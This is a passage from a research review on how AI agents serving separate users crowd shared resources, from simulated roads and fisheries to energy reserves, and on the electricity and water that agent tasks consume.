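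With the one-sentence warning added, the average trip became about 30 minutes longer. The agents' stated reasons suggest that each agent stayed where it was because it expected the others to move to the emptier road. In the run that the researchers analysed, 89% of those reasons mentioned that other drivers would switch or crowd a road. Hardly any agents moved, so the warning proved wrong.

This mistake slowed the agents themselves. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes. A driver who switched alone would take 26 minutes, saving 69. Yet the agents on the crowded road kept choosing it day after day. Ezaki and colleagues extended all ten runs to 100 days, and the crowding persisted in every one.

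Without a broadcast, the average was nearly as bad, but for a different reason. Each agent knew only its own travel times, but the agents drew the same conclusion from a slow trip. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 were on the other. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. The day after that, the crowd moved back.

Ezaki and colleagues attribute the extra travel time to a constant bias in how the agents respond, such as avoiding yesterday's emptier road every day, and to day-to-day variation in that response. When the agents saw yesterday's times, the bias added about 6 minutes and the variation about 5. Under the warning, almost all the extra time came from the bias. Similar agents can therefore cause large delays even when the crowd hardly swings between roads, and a test that looks only for sudden swings would miss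 this.

On day 31, the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. At least 96% of the agents rushed to the emptier road and moved the jam there. Over the following days they spread out, and the average travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

### Why it helped to warn only a few

The warning reduced travel time when only some agents received it. When agents saw only yesterday's travel times, about 70% took the road that had been less crowded, more than the ideal 50%. Only about 4% of warned agents took it. If 30% of the agents get the warning, the other 70% get only the times, and both groups behave as before, the share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%.

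In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when everyone did. The agents who avoided the emptier road made up for the ones who overcrowded it, but only partly, because the split between the roads varied more than a simple calculation predicts. Even the 65-minute average was no better than the 64 minutes that the plain tip had produced in groups of 50.

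### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a weaker effect on other companies' models. It raised the average by about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither kept choosing only one road. Both chose the emptier road even less often, but their choices also varied less from day to day, which offset much of the added time.

Letting the models reason before they chose did not reliably help. An agent gains nothing by thinking one step further about the crowd if the other agents do the same. GPT-5.4 mini did better with reasoning switched on, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning against about 92 without it. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting, even when it received the tip alone. Its trips took about 92 minutes with the tip and 90 when the warning was added.

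All of these agents had instructions to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another. Ezaki and colleagues also did not mix different companies' models on the same roads, so their experiment does not show how much a mixture would reduce the crowding.

### People and agents on the same roads

People did much better at the same game. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants, put them in groups of 20, and paid a bonus for short trips. Half the groups saw the previous day's times, and the other half got the tip and warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes, which is what they would have averaged if each person had chosen by flipping a coin.

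Some participants consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, and the two groups roughly balanced out. The agents behaved much more alike. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. The comparison is not exact, because the people and the agents played at different times and only the people earned money.

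Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The table includes the all-human and all-agent groups.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
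| 20 | – | about 96 min | about 96 min |

The people gradually moved to the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people chose that road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. They knew that some of the drivers were AI agents, but their guesses of the share averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. They may simply have stayed where trips were fast.

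If all 15 agents take one road, the five people can lower the average trip only to 70 minutes, by all taking the other road. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40. The actual average was 71 minutes, far below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the travellers who followed agents' choices bore most of the remaining delay.

Those seats had no real users, but on a real road the people who had let agents choose for them would bear the loss. A user might notice that her trips took twice as long as her neighbour's and choose the road herself. When an agent holds a restaurant table it may not need, the harm falls on strangers, so its user gets no such signal.

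### Copies that try to differ

To avoid a crowd, an agent has to do something its copies won't do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by giving 301 people and 16 language models simple prompts such as "name a city" or "name a colour". One group only had to give a valid answer. Another was rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

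| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed much less often when agreeing meant losing the reward, so the models did respond to the task. But they were far better at matching than at differing. When the goal was to differ, people agreed with their partners 4% of the time, as if each had picked at random from 25 answers. Copies of the same model agreed about a quarter of the time, as if they had picked from only about four.

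The models could readily list many more answers than they gave, and their written reasoning often described the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure. But a copy with the same idea of what is obscure may choose the same answer. Two copies that get the same message and have no randomness will always choose alike, however well they reason.

Ballestero and colleagues cut agreement between copies of a model to 12% by having the models list many answers and then pick one at random. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no statistically significant effect. Giving the models the age, occupation and other traits of real participants brought their answers closer to people's, but people were still better at choosing differently from one another. Models that reason in steps did better than others. Across the 16 models, copies of the best one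 gave the same answer 11% of the time, and copies of the worst 93%.

These are word games, and the researchers collected the models' answers in November 2025. Real users differ in where they live, what they can afford and when they are free, so their agents make different choices on many errands. The result matters most where users want nearly the same thing, such as the quickest way across town or a quiet restaurant nearby on a Friday.

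### Whether variety is the cure

If similarity causes the crowding, using a wider variety of models seems likely to reduce it. Ballestero and colleagues found that, when trying to differ, two different models chose the same answer a third as often as two copies of one model did. But models from different companies can still behave alike. Ross and colleagues found no detectable effect of sharing a provider, and in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the warning pushed all three companies' models the same way.

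Johnson (2026) goes further in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, arguing that variety can increase the risk. In his experiment, seven AI agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them at a time. Johnson reports that diverse models and learning from experience increase overload when capacity is scarce and reduce it when capacity is plentiful. The effect reverses where the resource can serve about half the agents. He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software, and a city with five stations to invest in diverse models that learn.

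The models were very small, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and included GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one, without reading instructions or reasoning about the other agents. Separate software then used the prediction and the true capacity, which the agents did not know, to set the probability that the agent would try to use the resource. Johnson argues that small models suit cars and other devices that must work without a reliable internet connection, but they are a poor guide to how a personal assistant behaves.

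The choice of baseline matters even more. The results for the "identical" agents that did best under scarcity came from a calculation that assumes each agent decides independently at random whether to use the resource, with a probability that matches capacity. With one place for seven agents, each tries one time in seven, and the resource overloads in 26% of rounds. Johnson's most elaborate population, which had diverse models that learned and formed groups, overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% expected if seven agents flipped fair coins.

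With six places, the comparison reverses. Coins matched to capacity make each agent try six times in seven, which overloads the resource in 34% of rounds, while fair coins overload it in under 1%. The two kinds of coin give the same result when there is room for half the agents, which is where Johnson finds the reversal. Much of his result may therefore come from matching demand to capacity rather than from having identical models. In his own comparison, identical agents that learned did worst of all under scarcity, so diversity helped among agents that learned.

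Johnson's experiment also shows that the pattern of similarity among agents matters. Agents with similar dispositions joined together, and the seven typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. When capacity was scarce, this split reduced overload (by 11.9 percentage points when there were two places) because it kept all seven from acting together. When capacity was plentiful, the groups made overload slightly worse.

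In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models. Three or four agents, who knew both the capacity and the number of players, competed for one or two places. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had instead flipped a coin weighted so that average demand equalled capacity, overload would have occurred in 26% to 31% of rounds, depending on the version of the game. With three agents and one place, however, the coins would also leave the place unused in about 30% of rounds. The comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs differed in other ways. Some agents were also given personalities, such as an optimist who expects the bar to be uncrowded.

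Mori and Johnson's explanation is more useful than their ranking of models. Identical agents can safely share a resource if each makes its own random choice with a suitable probability, but problems arise when they apply similar reasoning to the same recent history. By this account, sharing a resource requires variety in what agents do, which identical models can provide by randomising independently.

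It may be hard to get variety from the models themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer can train several accurate models on the same data without them all making the same mistakes. Retraining helps if a mistake came from randomness in the training process, but does little if it came from the data. For example, if the data contain no one from a small group of well-qualified applicants, every model may reject that group's members. Fixing this kind of mistake generally takes more data.

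### The defence of a single algorithm

Some scholars think the worry about monoculture is exaggerated. The most common objection to monoculture is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone it scores poorly will be shut out everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which deals mainly with hiring, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm may change who gets a job, but not how many people do. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up.

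They also reject the objection that a single algorithm takes away people's power to improve their prospects. In a model they cite, candidates gain from sending more applications when firms use different algorithms, but not when all firms use the same one. By that logic, a shared algorithm would remove one reason for agents to send employers large numbers of applications.

Objections about information are stronger. Several independent judges collectively know more than one judge who is no better than any of them, so a single algorithm may pick worse candidates. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but point out that one algorithm could average all the separate judgements. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose slightly better candidates than the separate algorithms did, and an ordinary single algorithm chose the worst. They are unsure whether anyone could build the combined algorithm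 in practice, because someone would have to collect all the separate judgements.

This defence extends only partly to resources that agents share. Restaurant tables resemble jobs, because one party's booking excludes another. Suppose 400 parties want dinner and 20 restaurants have 20 tables each. Even if all the agents rank the restaurants in the same order, everyone can eat, provided that the agents keep going down the list. But they send 400 requests to the first restaurant, 380 to the second and so on, for a total of 4,200, when 400 would have been enough if they had spread out. Hedden and Raghavan concede in a footnote that searches can fail when firms herd around the same candidates.

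The argument about a fixed number of places applies to jobs but not to roads. When 47 of 50 drivers take the same road, they all get onto it and slow one another down. Combining many judgements into one doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers who all get the same answer about which road is less crowded will still take the same road, even if the answer is more accurate.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit herding. Drug companies, for example, would not all pursue the same compound even if their software ranked it first, because only one of them could patent it. But competition can correct herding only if someone notices the gain from choosing differently and acts on it. Drivers have a similar reason to spread out, and the people in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment did. The GPT-5.4 mini agents mostly did not switch, even though they could have gained 69 minutes by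 doing so.

Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to be about exploration, and it applies directly to agents that serve users. Suppose a new restaurant is the best in town but has two bad evenings in its first week. If all agents share the same reviews and choose whatever has the best average so far, none of them sends anyone back, and nobody discovers the mistake. If the agents belong to several groups that don't share information, at least one group may have better early visits and keep sending people. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the information needed to identify the better of two options.

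They add that the danger shrinks if some people ignore the recommendation, if tastes differ enough, or if platforms deliberately show options they know little about, as Google and Netflix do. An agent that serves only its user has no reason to recommend such options on its own. Trying an unproven restaurant has a positive externality, since the user risks a bad dinner and most of the benefit goes to people who eat there later.

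## Can agents with separate users keep a shared resource from running out?

An overfished lake starts the next season with fewer fish, unlike a jammed road, which can be clear the next morning. Researchers usually use a simple game to test whether agents can keep such a stock from running out. Several agents take from a simulated stock each round, whatever they leave regrows, and the game ends if the stock collapses.

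### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced the best-known simulation of this problem, called GovSim. Five copies of one language model each play a fisher on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others caught, and discuss what to do. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. The fish stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months without collapsing. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep grazing on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

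Most of the models failed. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 7. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month. The better models overused the resource by about a fifth more when they could not talk to each other. But even with discussion, when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

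Piatti and colleagues then tried a version of a familiar moral test, "What if everybody did the same?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this addition, the resource lasted an average of four months longer.

The sentence may have worked mainly by telling the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not work out for themselves, rather than by prompting moral reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one no more than 30% of the time. The experiment does not separate the effect of thinking about everyone's behaviour from the effect of learning the right number.

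### Newer models at the same game

Later models have done better, though differences between the games make it hard to tell by how much. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, an agent that caught less than 7 tons in a round had to draw on its savings, and it starved if they ran out. The fish lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but the fishery was already the easiest of the three GovSim scenarios in 2024.

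*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports even better results for four agents with equal power. Five of the six models in its main results, including GPT-5, kept the resource from running out in every run. But so did GPT-4o, which had failed in almost half of its GovSim runs, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, so this game was probably easier than GovSim.

Borah's payment rule is one likely reason. An agent that takes $3 from the pool earns 1 point, but all four agents also earn points for what is left, so each loses 0.75. The taker gains only 0.25 points overall, while the other three lose 2.25 between them. In GovSim, an agent keeps its whole catch and loses nothing from overfishing until later months.

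### A shared energy reserve

Neither game shows at what point agents start to overuse a resource. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Draining the Energy Commons* by changing only how fast the resource regrew.

Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a customer who also generated power. Each customer needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night but had only 7.25 kWh left over from the day, a shortfall of 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total. The copies could cover the shortfall from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 kWh, started half full and refilled fastest when half full.

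In each of 24 rounds, an agent chose how much daytime energy to store in its own battery, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request at night, and how much of its customer's 3 kWh of flexible demand to switch off. If the reserve ran short, each agent got the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the grid at a high price.

The instructions told each agent to keep its own power on for as long as the run lasted. They also said that draining the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected regrowth. They could not talk to each other, see what the others had taken, or know when the run would end.

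The table shows how far, on average, the reserve fell below the level at which it regrew fastest. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | Shortfall to cover | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

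All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow enough to cover the agents' shortfall, but this required no restraint. If four agents each request the 2.75 kWh they lack, they take 11 kWh in total. The reserve can replace that much in the first two conditions but not in the other two, where the same requests drain it. The agents' success in the first two conditions is therefore weak evidence that they were trying to conserve the reserve.

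The agents needed to cut back only a little. With regrowth of 9.17 kWh, the group had to save 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, and slightly more as the reserve wore out with use. Each agent could have done this by switching off about a sixth of its flexible demand. Instead, the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of the 30 runs.

Under the experiment's equations, the reserve would have run out in about round 14 if every agent had requested its whole shortfall each night and contributed nothing. With Grok it ran out in round 14.3 on average, so those agents appear to have hardly held back. It lasted until about round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT.

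### Impatience and conflict of interest

The agents hurt themselves by relying on the reserve early. When regrowth was slowest, they met most of their early needs from the reserve, then made at least 93% of their purchases of expensive grid power in the second half of the run. A conflict of interest could explain this, because an agent that saves energy shares the benefit with three others. The agents may also have been impatient, giving too little weight to later rounds.

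Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the runs with two calculations. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time. In the second, called open access, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both calculations count each round a little less than the one before. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the previous one, service ten rounds from now counts about 60% as much as service today. With a factor of 0.90, it counts about 35% as much.

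The planner preserved the reserve at both weights, 0.95 and 0.90, so the agents could have avoided draining it. Under open access, self-interested agents also preserved it at 0.95, but at 0.90 they fell short by 35.6% and 58.2% in the two scarce conditions, almost the same shortfalls as Grok's. In these calculations, the reserve drained only when the agents were impatient and also had conflicting interests.

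This does not prove that the models weigh the future at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same pattern. An agent that looks only at tonight's shortfall would also drain the reserve, without weighing the future at all. The open-access calculation is also approximate, because it covers only policies that stay the same from round to round and assumes the game never ends.

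The two causes need different remedies in user-serving agents. A provider could correct impatience by training an agent to plan further ahead for its own user, but that would do little about a cost that falls entirely on strangers.

### Whether more reasoning helps

In the 2024 experiments, more capable models generally made the resource last longer. Piatti and colleagues found that a model's score on choosing sustainable catches alone accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. But most models used up the resource almost immediately, so that figure depends largely on a few strong models.

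More recent evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their scarcest condition with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve. In Borah's equal-power game, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini kept the resource going in only two of five runs, while GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before it answers, succeeded in all five. OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3 also succeeded every time.

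Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so. An agent that reasons more can better understand that the stock is shrinking, but it can also work out that it gains by taking more while others hold back.

The content of agents' reasoning may matter more than its length. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two methods in GovSim without discussion between agents. Agents that predicted the others' actions and then chose their best response caught 207 in total. Agents that first worked out how the whole group should divide the resource, then took their own share, caught 400. The second method depends on the agents seeing the same situation and arriving at the same division.

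### From four agents to hundreds

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write their strategies in advance, because the models are slow and expensive to run in large groups. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The researchers asked for a selfish strategy in half of the prompts and for one that served the group in the other half. They then ran groups of up to 256 programs.

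In a shared-stock game, each agent takes either a modest share or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, the stock fully recovers. One agent taking double leaves the next round's stock about 16% smaller in a group of four, but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64. The agent gets twice as much either way, but in the larger group its choice hardly affects how much it can take next.

Some strategies that worked in small groups did much worse in large ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded strategies. In groups of 64, even an entirely group-minded population scored only about halfway between the worst and best possible results. Group-minded programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, however, did well at every group size.

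Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could change their agent's model and instructions. Users compared results and tended to copy those who had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, welfare in the shared-stock game reached 91% of its possible range when users played in groups of four, and 56% of users had group-minded agents. In groups of 64, welfare reached 15% of its possible range, and 19% of users had group-minded agents.

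The researchers attribute this difference to chance groupings. If half of all users choose group-minded agents, a group-minded agent in a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance of being placed with three others like it. Such groups earn more, and other users copy them. In a group of 64, the chance that all the others are group-minded is practically zero, so users mostly see selfish agents earning more than group-minded ones.

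Real users might not behave this way. The simulation assumes that people know how well other users' agents are doing and switch freely, unaffected by habit, brand loyalty or concern for others. It also assumes that they can choose how selfish their agents are, but a provider's defaults could rule out some choices.

### When one agent has more power

In all these games, every agent has the same power, but real agents may differ in speed or access. Borah tested this by letting one agent act last, after seeing how much the other three took. He called it a "boss" if it had the same limit as the others and a "king" if it could take everything that remained.

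Across the six models in the main results, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs with equal agents, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. With GPT-5, it lasted in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king. Each model had only five runs in each game, so the individual percentages are rough, but the decline is large.

The boss had the same limit as everyone else, so the extra failures came from the order of play and what the boss could see. A booking agent that checks for cancellations every second has a similar advantage over people who look once a day. The king resembles an agent that can reserve as many tables as it likes. A booking site can remove that power by limiting reservations per customer, if it can tell which reservations belong to the same customer.

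### Agents that write their own laws

The villagers Elinor Ostrom studied protected their pastures with rules they made themselves. Rehm tested whether agents could do the same. His five agents discussed the fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs, tested them on a copy of the game and voted. A law that won a majority automatically applied in later rounds.

When fish were plentiful, self-government seemed to help. The share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests. The most common proposals were catch limits, and about a third of them passed.

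The benefit of making laws nearly disappeared under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could produce only 28 tons a round, enough to feed four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of runs ended without starvation, compared with none when the agents could not make laws. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but when a proposal's preview named the member to be expelled, they passed it only 1.6% of the time.

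Voters were more willing to accept a loss when they did not yet know who would bear it. Rehm presented one such law in different ways. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects.

In the harshest version, longer reasoning and a 100-ton reserve each raised the success rate to 27.5%. With longer reasoning, groups succeeded only when they expelled at least one agent. The reserve helped mostly by letting the group feed everyone, and 10 of the 11 successful runs kept all five agents. Rehm's main measure counts successes with and without expulsions equally, although an expelled agent's user would be unlikely to consider the run a success.

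### From the lake to real services

These experiments show that competent agents can use up a resource they could have preserved, but not how often this will happen to a real service. Most use three to five agents, and the largest has only 256 in a group. The stocks follow simple invented equations, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Results also depend on the wording of the agents' instructions. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents about their relationships, for example whether they trusted each other. In 10 of 12 comparisons with three agents, groups told they had good relations clearly did better than groups told they had bad ones. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral gave different results from not mentioning relations. A survival rate therefore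 depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a personal agent's instructions are mainly about its user.

In some ways, the games make cooperation easier than it would be in practice. GovSim agents can discuss limits every month and see what each other agent caught. A Muse agent and a dot that want the same restaurant table have no such meeting. The four energy agents could not talk either, but they knew how many of them shared the reserve.

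They could also see how much energy was left, whereas real agents rarely see the stock they deplete. An agent can find out whether one restaurant has a free table, but not how many tables across the city other agents are holding without needing them. It can tell that a free website still responds, but not how close its volunteers are to giving up. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a different game, which also involved attacks and false information about regrowth. They found that agents did less damage to the shared stock when they had information about its current level and about one another's reputations.

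The games also keep the same agents until the end, unless they starve or the group expels them, so an agent that overfishes this month has less to catch next month. But many real users leave before the damage affects them. Valuing each round at 90% of the one before is mathematically the same as having a 10% chance of leaving after every round. Under open access, that discount was enough to drain the energy reserve, so even an agent that plans perfectly for its user may overuse a resource that the user will soon stop needing.

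Future people are in a worse position because they cannot take part. If four new agents had taken over the energy reserve after round 12, the first four would have avoided nearly all the harm from draining it. The new agents could not have objected, voted or held back their own use in return. GovSim's newcomer comes closest to this situation, but it joins while there are still fish in the lake, and it can talk to the agents already there.

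## How large are the emissions and the draw on energy and water?

Agents can also burden future people by adding carbon dioxide to the air. They run in data centres, which use electricity and water, and they make choices for their users, such as which flight to book, that cause emissions elsewhere. The two sources of emissions need to be counted separately because they can differ enormously in size, as when an agent that uses very little electricity books a very polluting flight.

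### The electricity and water behind one prompt

The most thorough measurement of the energy used by an ordinary chatbot prompt comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power that the company's machines drew while serving its assistant, Gemini, and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 58% of this. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and overheads such as cooling. The figure excludes training the models, the internet connection and the user's own device.

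Other companies' figures are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2026), although Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain how OpenAI calculated the figure. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models that run efficiently.

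Google estimates that its median prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into CO2. Google lowers this figure to account for the clean power it buys. In 2024, the grids that supplied its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, but Google counted only 94 after subtracting its purchases. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.09 grams per prompt.

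The same prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops, for cooling. Elsworth and colleagues also cite a figure of 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) from the French company Mistral's assistant. Much of this gap probably arises because Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which covers more than cooling. A litre of water matters more in a dry region, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Google says its new data centres in dry regions will normally use air cooling, though elsewhere it relies on water because that saves electricity.

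### What a long agent task uses

An agent calls its model many times to complete one request, and each call may make the model reprocess everything the agent has read and done so far. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and about 96% of the tokens were earlier material being reprocessed.

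Hausfather estimates that this took 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. At the published rate for chatbot prompts, the total would have been 0.3 kWh. He had an exact count of his tokens, but Anthropic does not publish how much energy a token takes, so he relied on other people's estimates. The true total could plausibly be from 70 to 330 kWh. He says he uses these tools more than most people do. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), by Simon Couch, applies a similar method to Couch's sessions. Hausfather quotes its result as 41 Wh for a median session, compared with 600 Wh for his own.

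Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, directly measured the electricity used by an agent repairing faults in real software. The model ran on two graphics processors in a server, and the measurement covered the whole machine. Each task used about 830 Wh on average.

| What was counted | Energy | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Measured across Google's data centres |
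| Average prompt to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | Estimated from one user's token counts |
| Median coding session (*Electricity use of AI coding agents*) | 41 Wh | Estimated from one user's token counts |
| Median coding session (The Climate Brink) | 600 Wh | Estimated from one user's token counts |
| One software repair (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | Measured on one server |

The last figure is probably too high for a commercial service. The server worked for only one agent, and its graphics processors were almost idle while the agent ran commands and tests. Per token of output, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server handling many chatbot requests at once. At the busy server's rate, the repair would have taken only about 13 Wh. Sharing servers among users would remove only part of this difference, because some of it comes from the agent's growing record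 of its own work.

All of these agents wrote or repaired software. Booking a table probably takes much less re-reading than analysing a large set of maps, which Hausfather's agents did on his heaviest day. But Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have published energy figures for errands by Muse or dots, so 150 Wh is only a rough stand-in for the energy those errands use.

### Small prompts and a large total

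Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the total rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, and that use by data centres built for AI rose 50%. Global electricity demand grew by only 3% that year (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

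The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. That is almost the same as the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier in *Energy demand from AI*, even though investment has since boomed. Shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment have made much faster growth less likely before 2030.

Simple chatbot prompts account for very little of this electricity use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 0.09 TWh a year, about 0.02% of the 2025 total. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Most of the electricity goes to other uses, including training models, generating video, and the kinds of storage and computing that data centres already did before the AI boom.

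Total energy use can also grow quickly while each task becomes more efficient. Google reports the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and the IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. But people are using AI more, and for tasks that need more energy. Suppose someone replaces ten chatbot prompts, which use 2.4 Wh in total, with one agent task that uses 150 Wh. Even if the agent became ten times as efficient, the task would use 15 Wh, more than six times as much as the prompts it replaced.

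A median also doesn't reflect how much the heaviest tasks use. If 99 people each send a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh and one person sends an agent on a task that uses 150 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh. But the average is 1.74 Wh, and the agent accounts for 86% of the electricity. Google chose the median so that a few unusual prompts wouldn't skew its estimate of typical use. The median is therefore a fair guide to what one person's chatbot question uses, but multiplying it by billions of prompts gives a poor estimate of total electricity use.

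*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models AI electricity use at Australian universities. In the model, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity, so multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts that people type underestimates the total. The modelled total is about 3.4 times that estimate at present and about 15 times in a 2030 scenario with many more agents. A representative university uses 17.3 megawatt-hours (17,300 kWh) a year for AI in the present-day scenario and 287.4 in the 2030 one, with a range of 41.5 to 830.7 for 2030. These results depend on assumptions about which tasks people do and how commercial models work.

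### How much of the total belongs to agents

Nobody knows what share of the electricity used by data centres goes to agents. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI, let alone how much of that use involves agents. Hausfather cites Anthropic's finding that 97% of use of its models through its programming interface follows patterns associated with automation. But that figure covers only one kind of customer at one company, and it doesn't measure electricity.

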